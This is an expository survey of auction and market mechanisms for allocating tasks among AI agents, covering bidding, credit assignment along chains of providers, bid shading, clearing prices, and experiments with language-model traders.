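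Training could improve agents' forecasts of their own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses an agent's successes and failures during training to teach it to state, at each step, how likely the whole job is to succeed. An agent could use this estimate to decide when to give up. But better estimates don't always lead to better decisions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that models rated their chances more informatively after also considering the effort involved, but didn't become better at declining tasks. Providers might also learn what to bid from past profits and losses, without stating a probability.

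Fradkin and Krishnan favour scoring auctions, which choose the winner on price and on quality or reliability. In the two-provider example, the buyer could score each provider by multiplying its success rate by what the buyer would keep from each success after paying for it. The small provider scores 0.60 × ($1.00 − $0.083) = $0.55 and the large one scores 0.90 × ($1.00 − $0.333) = $0.60. The large provider therefore wins, whereas choosing on price alone would wrongly pick the small one.

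A router using the same success rates would also choose the large provider. The auction does better only when asking prices contain information the router lacks. For example, if the large provider is busy and its cost rises to $0.40, its break-even ask rises to $0.444, its score falls to $0.50, and the small provider wins. A router that assumed the usual cost would still choose the large provider and lose five cents of welfare.

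The success rates should come from records rather than from the bidders. If the small provider sincerely believed it succeeded 66% of the time instead of 60%, it would win every task, and the small models that Suvarna and colleagues tested were off by much more than six percentage points. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest basing the quality score on the accuracy of a provider's past forecasts, its reputation for similar tasks and, where somebody can verify finished work, how often that work passed.

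### Bids for several budgets

Many agents do better with more computing, which a single probability of success does not show. In MarketBench, a version of GPT-5.2 with better tools and twice as much time solved 35 of the 50 tasks instead of 24, but used 321 million tokens instead of 4.4 million. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that providers should state their chance of success at several budgets. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with $0.05 of computing, 80% with $0.15 and 85% with $0.50. A buyer who values success at $1.00 should choose the $0.15 budget, for an expected gain of $0.65, while a buyer who values it at $10 should choose the $0.50 budget.

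This requires several forecasts from agents that struggle to make one, and Fradkin and Krishnan would not try it until single forecasts are reliable. However, keeping to a budget may be easier than predicting one. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, its working time was typically off by a factor of only 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. A provider could therefore sell a fixed amount of work and let the buyer estimate the chance of success from past results. But allowing Astra about 16 times as long raised its score on only about a quarter of tasks. In 14 of 158 runs whose transcripts could be classified, it appeared to finish and then wait.

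### Paying for a better estimate

A provider can often improve its forecast by starting the work, for example by searching its documents for relevant material. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is worth the cost. It treats the question as a version of the Pandora's box problem, in which someone can pay to open boxes of unknown value before choosing one.

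In the two-provider example, the buyer can get $0.60 of value from the large provider without an inspection. Suppose an inspection would reveal whether the small provider can do the task. There is a 60% chance that it can, in which case the buyer would get $0.95 of value instead of $0.60. The inspection is worth 0.60 × $0.35 = $0.21, and the buyer should pay for it if it costs less than that.

With many providers, the buyer can give each one a reservation price, which is how much the best alternative would have to be worth for inspecting that provider to just break even. If inspecting the small provider costs $0.03, its reservation price u satisfies 0.60 × ($0.95 − u) = $0.03, so u is $0.90. In the classic version of the problem, the best policy is to inspect providers in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best value found exceeds every remaining reservation price. Fisch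 and colleagues adapt this policy so that a router can also hire a provider without inspecting it.

They tested the router on mathematics problems, on questions that require a document search, and on a choice among more than 100 models. For mathematics, the cheap estimate used results on similar problems, and the expensive estimate, made by inspecting a model, also used the first 20 tokens of its reasoning. They measured loss as the value lost through bad choices plus the cost of inspections, averaged over a range of inspection costs. On mathematics, the router's loss was 0.105, compared with 0.117 using cheap estimates alone and 0.128 inspecting every time. On the document questions, its loss was 0.118, compared with 0.150 using cheap estimates alone and 0.141 inspecting every time. With more than 100 models, the router barely improved on cheap estimates alone, at 0.386 against 0.393, but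 inspecting every model would have cost far more than it gained.

Fisch and colleagues also tried a decentralised version, in which one provider decides whether to pay for a better estimate of a task's value. The platform sets a price equal to the best rival's estimated value, and the provider may buy the task at that price. A better estimate is most useful when the price is close to what the provider expects the task to be worth, because the right decision is least obvious then. This method assigned tasks well when the rivals' estimates were accurate.

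When the platform's estimates of rivals' value were noisy, the provider's profits rose but the assignment of tasks got worse. Suppose the provider would produce $0.80 of value and its best rival $0.60, but the platform overestimates the rival at $0.85 and so sets the provider's price at $0.85. The provider refuses to pay, the rival gets the task, and welfare falls by $0.20. Knowing its own value precisely doesn't help the provider, because the error is in the price.

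## Does payment reach every provider that added value?

When several providers work on a task in turn, the price at each step determines what the earlier providers earn. A wrong price can therefore pay them the wrong amount as well as send a job to the wrong agent. In the report example, the user pays the $1.00 only at the end, long after the search agent has finished, so some method has to divide that dollar between the search and the writing. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

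Simple payment rules are bad at rewarding providers for the value they add. Suppose the search agent could spend an extra 2 cents on a better search, which would raise any writer's chance of a correct report by three percentage points and so add 3 cents of value. At a fixed price per search, the agent gains nothing from the extra work and won't do it. If it gets half of whatever the user pays, it gains 1.5 cents on average, which doesn't cover the extra 2 cents. A manager could estimate the search's contribution by running the chain with and without it, but would have to pay for many extra runs.

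In the market solution, each agent buys the task in its current state, works on it, and sells it to the next agent. The writer buys the question together with the sources and collects the user's $1.00 if the report is correct. Better sources make the task worth $0.03 more to every writer, so competing writers bid about $0.03 more for it, provided they can recognise better sources. The search agent now has a reason to spend the extra $0.02, and nobody has to calculate what the search contributed.

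### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

John Holland proposed an early version in 1985 for programs made of many small rules. Each rule had a condition and an action, and the rules whose conditions held bid for the right to act. The winners paid their bids to the rules that had acted just before them. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass water hand to hand at a fire.

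Suppose each rule bids 10% of the money it holds. A writing rule that earns $1.00 per run gets richer until it holds $10. Its bid is then $1.00, so it pays out as much as it earns. The search rule before it now receives $1.00 per run and gets richer in the same way. Over many runs, the reward reaches earlier and earlier rules, even though each rule trades only with its neighbours.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that Holland's systems, which used the bucket brigade, never linked rules into chains that solved interesting problems, and attributes this to unclear ownership. Many rules acted at the same time and usually shared any reward, so a rule could profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm. If ten rules equally share $1.00 for a report, a rule that contributed nothing gets the same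 $0.10 as the rule that did the search.

Baum's 1996 paper *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* proposed an alternative called the Hayek machine, after the economist. Its prices gradually come to estimate the future reward from letting a particular agent act. The agent with the highest estimate acts next, and a new agent can enter only if it seems likely to do better than its direct competitors.

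In the version from 2000, each agent is a short program with its own money. An agent looks at the current state of the problem and calculates a number that serves as its estimate of what the state will be worth after it acts. It bids that number, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any outside reward plus the next winner's bid. Agents that lose money disappear. Rich agents create altered copies of themselves, giving each some starting money in return for a share of its profits.

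Baum and Durdanovic built their system on principles that Miller and Drexler had also discussed: everything has an owner, trade is voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. The auction sells the entire problem to one agent at a time, so it is always clear who should get a reward. The owner can keep the problem by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Money enters the system only as reward for solving problems, and agents that accept losing trades go broke. As long as agents refuse such trades, a newcomer can therefore get rich only by increasing the total reward.

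To test the principles, Baum and Durdanovic broke them one at a time. When agents could create money, the system learned to exploit this and stopped solving problems. When a tax on computing drained money too quickly, only more or less random agents were left. In another trial, a lottery chose the winner of each auction, with odds proportional to the bids, so the highest bidder was no longer certain to win.

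The main test was a puzzle in which the system copies a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. With the lottery, the system never solved puzzles of more than six blocks. The intact system learned to solve almost all random puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, while the rival methods the researchers tried or cited solved puzzles of eight blocks at most. This is strong evidence that the accounting rules matter, at least among simple programs that are kept or removed according to their profits. *Economy of Minds* has since extended the design to language models with different prompts.

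### The theorem about second-price auctions

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that agents in one of these systems, each pursuing its own profit, would settle on the best overall sequence of actions. That system sells the task by second-price auction at every step.

Their proof begins with what the agents ought to bid. An agent's "Q-value" in a given state of the task is the total reward to expect, after costs, if that agent acts now and the best available agents act from then on. If every agent bid its Q-value, the highest bidder would always be the agent that should act next, and the auctions would produce the best overall plan.

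An agent in a second-price auction does best to bid what the task is worth to it. The remaining problem is to make the task worth exactly its Q-value to each agent, which Chang and colleagues do through resale. The winner of an auction earns

profit = reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step).

The reward is any money that comes from outside during the step, minus the cost of the work. γ makes later money count slightly less, and can be set to 1 for a task that takes a few minutes.

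No resale follows the last step of the report, so writers A and B bid what the searched task is worth to them, $0.90 and $0.85. A search agent with costs of $0.05 can therefore expect to sell the searched task for $0.90, so the unsearched question is worth $0.85 to it, which is also the welfare from the whole chain. The same reasoning works backwards through any number of steps, with each agent looking only one sale ahead.

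Chang and colleagues proved that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. This guarantee is weaker than the one in a single second-price auction, because the value of the task now depends on later bids. Honest bidding is certain to be an agent's best choice only if later agents bid honestly too.

The formula also pays out more than it collects. Writer A pays B's bid of $0.85, but the search agent receives A's bid of $0.90, so the other $0.05 has to come from outside. If A bid $5.00, it would still pay only $0.85, but the search agent would receive $5.00. Search agents would then bid almost that much for a question that can never bring in more than $1.00. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

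Bad outcomes can also be stable. Suppose B bids $100 and A bids nothing. B wins every report and pays nothing. A would have to pay $100 to win one, so neither has a reason to change, even though B, the worse writer, writes every report.

Their remedy for both problems is to give every agent an identical copy. A and its copy both bid $0.90, so the winner pays $0.90, the search agent receives $0.90, and there is no shortfall to cover. The copies also discourage agents from bidding too low or too high, because an agent that bids too low loses to its copy, and one that bids too high may have to pay its copy's equally inflated bid.

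Chang and colleagues tested this with agents that learned to bid from their own profits. In one test, the agents had to move along a row of six positions to a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Without copies of each agent, no version found the best route, and agents learned to bid close to zero in the two versions where the seller received exactly what the buyer paid. With copies, the version that paid sellers the second-highest bid learned fastest, and its bids were closest to the Q-values. When sellers received the highest bid but buyers paid the second-highest, the agent that moved away from the reward outbid the one that moved towards it, even with copies. Learning agents may therefore miss the equilibrium the theorem describes unless sellers receive exactly what buyers pay.

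### When there is only one buyer

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that real markets won't contain exact copies. A writer that competes with its own copy pays the full $0.90 for a task worth $0.90 and makes no profit. Its operator would stay out, because taking part carries some risk. No operator would create a copy that destroys its own profit, and operators try to stop others from copying their models.

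Gemp and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, therefore studied similar agents with different costs, data or instructions. They compared three auctions that Chang and colleagues had also used. Here is how each would work in the report example, first with both writers and then with A alone.

| Auction | A and B bid: A pays | Searcher receives | Only A bids: A pays | Searcher receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
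| Second-price, platform covers the shortfall | $0.85 | $0.90 | $0 | $0.90 |
| Second-price, searcher gets what A pays | $0.85 | $0.85 | $0 | $0 |
| First-price | just over $0.85 | just over $0.85 | almost $0 | almost $0 |

With two writers, the search agent receives about $0.85 in every auction, which covers its $0.05 cost. If A is the only bidder, it wins with any bid, so in both budget-balanced auctions the search agent receives almost nothing, can't cover its costs and leaves the market. The chain, worth $0.85 per report, then stops operating. The platform could keep it running by paying the search agent $0.90 itself, but this would use up nearly all the value of the report.

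A market with only one buyer is called a monopsony. The collapse hurts the buyer too, since A would earn $0.80 per report if it paid the search agent $0.10. The collapse happens because A bids after the search agent has already spent its money, when a low bid can no longer prevent the search.

Gemp and colleagues showed this in a simulated network of translators. Each agent translated from one particular language to another, and a text that reached its target language earned $1.00. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, but going through Spanish cost $0.02, so the agents had to find the cheaper route.

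With one agent for each translation, the network collapsed under both budget-balanced auctions. A sole buyer in the middle of a route paid almost nothing, so the agents before it couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy removed a bidder from an earlier auction, which often left another sole buyer. A language with two outgoing translators could have the same problem, because it might have only one that led towards the target. When the platform covered the shortfall, the network survived, but the subsidy reached $0.88 for a single sale.

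When several agents offered each translation, at costs that varied by up to 50% in either direction, the market found the best route from French to Korean, at a total cost of $0.04, without a subsidy. Gemp and colleagues tried four bidding methods. Two of them worked with two agents per translation, and all four worked with four. One of the other two failed with only two agents because it bid at random around its estimate of the lowest winning bid, so it lost half the time even when the estimate was perfect.

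The collapse happens partly because each agent considers only its profit on the current sale. A sole writer that planned ahead would pay its searcher enough to stay in business. A could also promise a price before the search begins, or the search agent could set a minimum price. In the example, any minimum between $0.05 and $0.90 would save the chain. Sole buyers therefore probably do less damage among firms with long-term contracts than in these experiments, but agents that buy single queries from strangers have no such contracts.

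Rivalry also affects how much the search agent keeps. If it has no rivals, it gets the unsearched question for almost nothing and keeps about $0.80. Suppose there is a second agent whose search is worse, so writers would pay only $0.65 for the question after it. This rival can bid up to $0.60 for the unsearched question, so the better agent has to pay the platform or user selling it about $0.60 and keeps $0.20, the extra value of its better search. If the rival were just as good, the search agent would keep nothing. Resale pays a provider for what it adds beyond its closest substitute, so a useful provider that is easy to replace earns little more than its costs.

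### Markets of language models

After the translation test, Gemp and colleagues used first-price auctions with real language models. Models estimate their own chances poorly, so each agent had a small neural network that learned how to bid using past sales and costs. The most successful method, called mirror descent, separately learns a task's value and what fraction of it to bid. It lowers the fraction after a win, because a lower bid might also have won, and raises it after a loss.

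The platform also ran an assessor, a language model that rated each agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be at that point in the task. The agents based their bids on these ratings.

In the first test, the agents answered questions about 1,000 invented corporate scandals. An encyclopedia, news reports, technical journals and social media posts each contained part of the story, and one document often revealed what to look for in the next. Two competing agents searched each source, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones, and a sales agent wrote the answer.

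The second test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two of ten paragraphs. Ten agents could each read one paragraph, and three others could answer the questions.

In both tests, the market used only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. The central baseline was a single model that chose what to look up next. Costs are per question and include the assessor.

| System | News: correct | News: cost | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: cost |
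|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Central, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |

On the news questions, the market using mirror descent came within about five percentage points of the expensive central model at a tenth of the cost. It beat a central version of the same cheap model by 25 points and cost about three times as much. On HotpotQA, it only matched the cheap central model and cost eight times as much. The assessor accounted for nearly all of that cost, while the agents' own work cost 0.019¢, less than half as much as the cheap central model.

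The bidding method greatly affected the results. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did worse than the cheap central model in both tests. It compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition reduced profit margins, even a winning bid could earn less than that average, and the agents learned to bid too low. Bad bidding can therefore make a market fail even when its workers are capable and its rules are sound.

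These results support the claim that a market can pay for a chain of work and still leave its participants a profit. They are weaker evidence that bidding beats central direction. The market agents had been trained on many earlier questions, while the central models received only written instructions. In the news test, the assessor was also instructed to give the sales agent a very low score until the necessary facts were available. This helped the market decide when to stop searching, which is much of the difficulty. A fairer comparison would be with a router that had the same ratings and training but no bids.

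The third test used harder mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection, with the more capable Gemini 3.5 Flash. Three agents bid to propose a solution, three to check it, three to improve it and one to submit it. The market bought another round of work only if some agent valued it more than the submitter valued the current answer.

The market solved 74.8% of the problems, compared with 69.2% for a single attempt and 71.8% when the system always made two improvements. It averaged only 0.28 improvements per problem. A central router that used written instructions to decide whether to continue solved 72.6%, averaging 0.24 improvements per problem. The market's advantage of about two percentage points over this router is statistically significant, but the market had again been trained and the router had not. Gemp and colleagues counted improvements rather than the money spent, which rises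 with the amount of text the models process.

Gemp and colleagues' market depends on a central assessor, so it isn't fully decentralised. It also requires one agent to finish before the next begins, so two searches can't run at the same time. This restriction comes from Baum's fix for the bucket brigade, which relies on clear ownership. If two agents work on a task together, nobody clearly owns it, and they need another rule for dividing the sale price. Gemp and colleagues don't study what happens when agents bid maliciously or agree to keep their bids low, and leave both for later work.

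### How much welfare bid shading loses

Gemp and colleagues preferred first-price auctions because these auctions need no subsidy and passed more money back along the chain. But bidders may shade their bids, and the task can then go to a worse agent. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) ask how much welfare a single auction can lose this way.

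The analysis uses an established measure called the price of anarchy, which is the lowest possible ratio of the welfare at an equilibrium to the welfare from always choosing the best bidder. For first-price auctions with one item, economists already knew that this ratio is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, however the bidders' values are distributed.

The proof starts from what a bidder could earn by abandoning its usual strategy. Suppose it values the task at v and the highest rival bid is p. It could choose its bid t at random between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − t). A winning bid of t earns v − t, and multiplying this by the density gives 1, so the expected profit is at least the length of the range above p, which is (1 − 1/e)v − p. At an equilibrium, the bidder must already earn at least this much on average, or it would switch. When all bidders keep to their usual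 strategies, the winning bid is at least p, so the bidder's profit plus the winning bid averages at least (1 − 1/e)v. Welfare is the sum of all bidders' profits and the payment, so applying this bound to the bidder with the highest value shows that average welfare is at least 63% of what that bidder would produce.

If A values the task at $0.90 and the highest rival bid is $0.40, the random strategy earns at least $0.17. Adding the $0.40 payment gives at least $0.57, which is 63% of $0.90.

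The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, if the bidders' values are independent, meaning that knowing one bidder's value doesn't help predict another's. AI agents' values are not independent overall, because an easy question is easy for most of them. But bidders can see the question, and Trivedi and colleagues proved that the guarantee approaches 86.5% as the values get closer to being independent once the question is known. In their data, knowing a rival's value barely improved predictions of a model's value after the question was taken into account. They point out that their method makes this result more likely, because it estimates every model's value from its performance on similar questions.

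Close competition also helps. Suppose at least two bidders always value the task at a fraction α or more of the expected best value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid at or above that level, so welfare can't fall below it, and the bidders secure at least 63% of whatever value lies above it. The guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α/e.

If a rival is always worth at least half the expected best, α is 0.5 and the guarantee is 82%. If A and B always value the searched task at $0.90 and $0.85, the guarantee is about 98%.

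Few rivals are that dependable, but agents that are sometimes weak can still provide strong competition if there are enough of them. Trivedi and colleagues also calculated the guarantee when a group of agents reaches 90% of the expected best value only nine times in ten. The guarantee is 63% with two agents, 74% with four, and 84% with 16.

These figures are for the worst case, and simulated losses were much smaller. Trivedi and colleagues used EmbedLLM, a dataset of 112 language models' scored answers to more than 30,000 questions. They estimated each model's value for a question from its success on the 16 most similar ones, minus a cost that rose with the model's size. With 110 models bidding, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare, and 98.8% when bidders chose the most harmful strategies that barely reduced their own profit. Sending each of 20 types of question to the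 best model for that type achieved 89.4%, and using the best single model for everything achieved 78.1%.

The comparison with central routing favors the bidders, because they are given their own value for each question while the router is given only the question's type. Trivedi and colleagues calculated those values from past results on similar questions, which a router could also store. With the same records, it could choose the best model every time. Real agents would also have less exact estimates of their own values. The simulation mainly shows that bid shading reduces welfare only slightly when many models compete.

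Small markets can do worse. In one group of four models with similar strengths, the winner shaded its bid by 12.3% on average, and the auction lost 0.4% of the best possible welfare. A strong general model facing three weaker or specialised ones shaded its bid by 29.1%, and the loss rose to 5.1%. Trivedi and colleagues found a loss of 0.8% in a group with two general models and two weak ones. These guarantees and simulations all assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium, and agents that are still learning might do much better or worse.

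### Small losses at each sale, large ones along a chain

These results cover a single auction, where shading causes harm only if the wrong bidder wins. By this measure, an auction with one bidder is perfectly efficient, because the only bidder wins even if it pays nothing. But the same auction can destroy a chain of providers by leaving the previous provider without income.

Less extreme shading also builds up over several steps. Suppose five agents work on a task worth $1.00, and ignore their costs. The task changes hands four times after the first agent finishes. The first agent receives about $0.59 if each buyer shades by 12.3%, and about $0.25 if each shades by 29.1%. When early work is expensive, as when a search agent has to build an index, the chain could fail even though every auction picks the right winner.

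A platform can reduce shading by entering its own model as a bidder. In the proposal from Trivedi and colleagues, the platform announces what each task is worth to its model and bids exactly that amount, so no bidder can win with a lower bid. This gives the same welfare guarantee as a dependable rival, but the platform's model needs to reach the fraction α of the best value only on average, not on every task. The platform can also exclude weak bidders in advance. In simulations, excluding the weakest did little harm, but stricter limits began to remove models that would have been best for some questions.

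The platform's bid could also prevent the single-buyer collapse. If the platform had a mediocre writer that valued the searched task at $0.45, A would have to bid at least that much to win, and the search agent would cover its $0.05 cost. But the platform would then be competing with the providers it serves, and the guarantee depends on the platform stating its own model's value honestly.

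## Do AI traders arrive at workable prices?

The guarantees for auctions with shaded bids assume that the bidders have reached an equilibrium. Reaching one is harder when many services are for sale at once. Prices that clear the market may not exist, and even if they do, the traders may never find them.

### When no prices clear the market

Suppose one search slot and one translation slot are for sale. Buyer 1 is researching foreign court cases and needs both slots. The pair is worth $3 to it, and either slot alone is worth nothing. Buyer 2 needs only one slot, and either is worth $2 to it.

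The best allocation gives both slots to buyer 1, for $3 of welfare instead of $2. By the first welfare theorem, any clearing prices would lead to this allocation, so at those prices buyer 1 would take both slots and buyer 2 would take none. Buyer 2 stays out only if each slot costs at least $2, so the two slots together would cost at least $4. Buyer 1 will pay at most $3 for both, so no clearing prices exist.

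Further price adjustments wouldn't help the sellers. At $1.60 each, the pair costs $3.20, so buyer 1 drops out. If buyer 2 takes the search slot, the translation slot goes unsold. When its seller cuts the price to $1.30, the pair costs $2.90 and buyer 1 returns, but buyer 2 now wants the translation slot too because it is cheaper. The translation slot's price rises to $1.45, which brings the pair to $3.05, so buyer 1 leaves again and the search slot goes unsold.

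Kelso and Crawford, in *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (1982), found a condition that rules this out. Services are gross substitutes for a buyer if a rise in the price of one never makes the buyer want less of another whose price hasn't changed. Buyer 2 meets this condition, but Buyer 1 doesn't. Buyer 1 buys both slots at $1 each, but if translation rises to $2.50, it also stops buying search, which still costs $1. Kelso and Crawford proved, for firms hiring workers, that if every firm meets the condition, clearing salaries exist and firms can get very close to them by raising their offers in small steps.

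Some markets clear without the condition. If buyer 2 valued a slot at only $1.40, prices of $1.45 each would work. But Gul and Stacchetti later showed that for any buyer who violates the condition, there is some group of other buyers, each wanting a single item, with whom no clearing prices exist.

Chains of AI services contain many complements, which are worth more together than apart. The resale markets of Gemp and colleagues partly avoid the problem complements pose, because each agent buys the whole task in its current state instead of collecting slots from several sellers.

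Another remedy is to sell the bundle as one service. Buyer 1 values search and translation together at $3 and buyer 2 values them at $2, so any price between those figures clears the market for the package. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies called integrators sell such packages. In its example, a city wants to detect traffic incidents. The city's camera images must stay on its own systems, and the model that interprets them runs on a cloud provider's machines, so neither the city nor the provider can plan for both. One integrator packages the cameras with the software that processes their images, another packages the model, and agents buy the complete service. If the cameras can handle 50 requests at a time and the model 80, then 50 slots go on sale.

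Lovén and colleagues proved that packages of this kind satisfy the substitutes condition if each task needs at most one package and an agent's tasks don't depend on each other. A shared budget makes tasks depend on each other, and agents with fixed budgets are common in the payment systems described earlier. When each agent wants only one package and only one kind suits each task, an auction with rising prices can find the clearing prices, according to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026).

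Bundling can also reduce welfare. If two buyers each want a single slot worth $2, selling the slots separately produces $4 of welfare, while selling them as a package to one buyer produces only $2. The integrator therefore has to guess what buyers will want to combine. If it owns the only useful package, it can also charge far more than its costs. Lovén and colleagues leave out this markup because their integrators don't pursue profits of their own.

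In the simulations, the market's allocation rule always found the best allocation when either all or none of the services that relied on one machine also relied on a second. Adding one partial overlap made the rule miss the best allocation in 14.7% of the high-load rounds. Packaging fixed this, but the market then accepted fewer tasks. The market also didn't clearly beat posted prices. It did better at medium load, but at high load a posted price that responded to demand did better in four of six settings.

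### When prices exist but adjustment never reaches them

The textbook procedure for finding clearing prices is the trial and error that Lange proposed for his planning board. Herbert Scarf showed in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) that this procedure can continue forever without reaching clearing prices, even when they exist.

One of his examples has three traders and three goods, which could be hours of search, writing and checking. The first trader owns an hour of search and wants equal amounts of search and writing. The second owns an hour of writing and wants writing and checking, and the third owns an hour of checking and wants checking and search. If every service is priced at $1.00 an hour, the market clears, because each trader sells half of its hour and buys half an hour of the other service it wants.

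Now suppose search starts at $1.20 an hour. The first trader's hour is worth $1.20, and an hour of search plus an hour of writing costs $2.20, so it can afford 0.545 hours of each. The third trader's hour is worth $1.00, so it can afford 0.455 hours each of checking and search. The second trader still takes half an hour of writing and half an hour of checking.

Search is overpriced, but total demand for it is exactly one hour, so its price doesn't move. Demand for writing is 1.045 hours, so writing gets more expensive, and demand for checking is 0.955 hours, so checking gets cheaper. These changes then lower the price of search, but by that time writing is overpriced. The overpricing moves from search to writing to checking and back to search without shrinking.

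Complements cause the problem here too. Arrow, Block and Hurwicz had proved a year earlier that the same procedure settles when all goods are gross substitutes. Scarf's result also assumes a rather artificial way of trading, in which somebody announces prices and nobody trades until those prices clear the market. In most real markets, people trade as they go, at any price that two of them accept.

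### People and random bidders

Vernon Smith tested trading of this kind in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). He privately told each buyer the most they could pay and each seller the least they could accept. Buyers and sellers called out offers, and anybody could accept one. Economists call this a double auction, and most large stock exchanges use a version of it. The traders did not know the clearing price, but within a few rounds they were trading close to it.

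Smith's traders were people who stood to gain from a good price, so their intelligence might explain the result. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder replaced people with programs that made random bids and offers, except that a buyer could not bid more than its value and a seller could not ask for less than its cost. These programs captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade on average, much the same as human traders in the same markets. When Gode and Sunder removed the limits on bids and offers, the share of gains captured fell sharply in some markets.

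The rules of the auction explain much of this. A buyer with a high value can make high bids, so it often has the best bid and trades early. A pair that would lose money by trading can't trade. Mistakes also lose the market little money. If a buyer with a value of $1.75 trades in place of one with a value of $2.25, the market loses $0.50.

However, the random traders' prices were much noisier than people's, and they didn't improve from one round to the next because the programs learned nothing. Those prices would be a poor signal to an outside observer, even though the goods went to the right buyers.

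### Language models in Smith's market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) recreates one of Smith's markets with language models as the traders. Each of the 11 buyers has a private maximum price and each of the 11 sellers a private minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. At the clearing price of $2.00, six pairs trade, and the total possible gain is $7.50 a round.

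On each turn, a program picks an agent at random to make an offer. The agent sees its own price limit, the best current bid and ask, and the history of offers. A bid that reaches the lowest ask produces a trade, a bid that beats the best bid replaces it, and the exchange rejects any lower bid. A round lasts 300 turns, and each agent can trade once per round. Struski and colleagues ran ten sessions of five rounds with each of three models.

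| Traders | Trades, round 1 and 5 | Average price, round 1 and 5 | Typical distance from $2.00, round 1 and 5 | Share of possible gains, round 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 5, 6 | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5, 6.2 | $2.33, $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.1 | $1.94, $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.5 | $2.00, $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |

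Only the market of GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, moved steadily towards the clearing price, and after five rounds its prices were still about as scattered as human traders' prices were in their first round. Prices in the other two markets moved up and down without a clear trend. GPT-5.4 traders achieved only 36% of the possible gains in their fourth round. Average prices can be misleading, because GPT-5.4's prices averaged exactly the clearing price of $2.00 in a round in which its traders missed more than half of the gains.

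Trade counts were low because agents haggled in small steps, with most improved offers changing the price by one cent. At that rate, closing the gap between a best bid of $1.00 and a best ask of $3.00 takes about 200 turns, but completing six trades in 300 turns allows an average of only 50 turns per trade. Gemini agents accepted offers when the gap was still about $0.50 on average. GPT-5.4 agents nearly always waited until the gap had almost disappeared, and many rounds ended before that happened.

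GPT-5.4-mini's sellers haggled the same way, but nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than $0.25. Its better results may therefore come from less stubborn bargaining. Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to compare models of different sizes.

GPT-5.4 agents also made an odd mistake. After one side had posted the first offer, agents on the other side nearly always opened with their own limit, the price that would leave them no profit. They could have started with a price more favorable to themselves and conceded later.

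### Rules or skill?

Gode and Sunder's result suggests that a good auction needs very little from its traders. The language models were far more capable than the random programs, yet they left much larger gains unclaimed. The comparison is loose because Struski and colleagues didn't run random traders in their market. The gap probably arises because random offers move in large jumps, so buyers' and sellers' prices soon meet, while a language model that concedes very little can keep them apart until time runs out.

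On this reading, the double auction works for people partly because they get tired of haggling. An exchange for AI agents could replace that pressure with a rule that each new offer must move by at least $0.10, which would close the $2.00 gap in about 20 turns. It could also avoid haggling by asking each agent for one sealed offer and calculating the clearing price. Struski and colleagues tested neither change.

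The 300-turn limit also makes the models look worse. Struski and colleagues accept that GPT-5.4 might make more trades with a longer round, and the instructions mention a cap on orders without saying how large it is. An operator could tell its agent to close within ten turns. But long haggling isn't practical for a purchase of a few cents, because every turn takes computing.

### Matching by rule and by conversation

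Under some rules, agents state what they want only once. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several such rules with free negotiation. Five agents on one side of the market, such as job seekers, each needed a partner from the five on the other side, such as companies. There were no prices, and every agent knew everyone's preferences.

One of the rules was deferred acceptance, which many cities use to assign pupils to schools. Each job seeker submits a ranking of companies, and a program applies to the first one on the list. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until there are no more rejections. If the rankings are honest, the result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than the partners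 they got.

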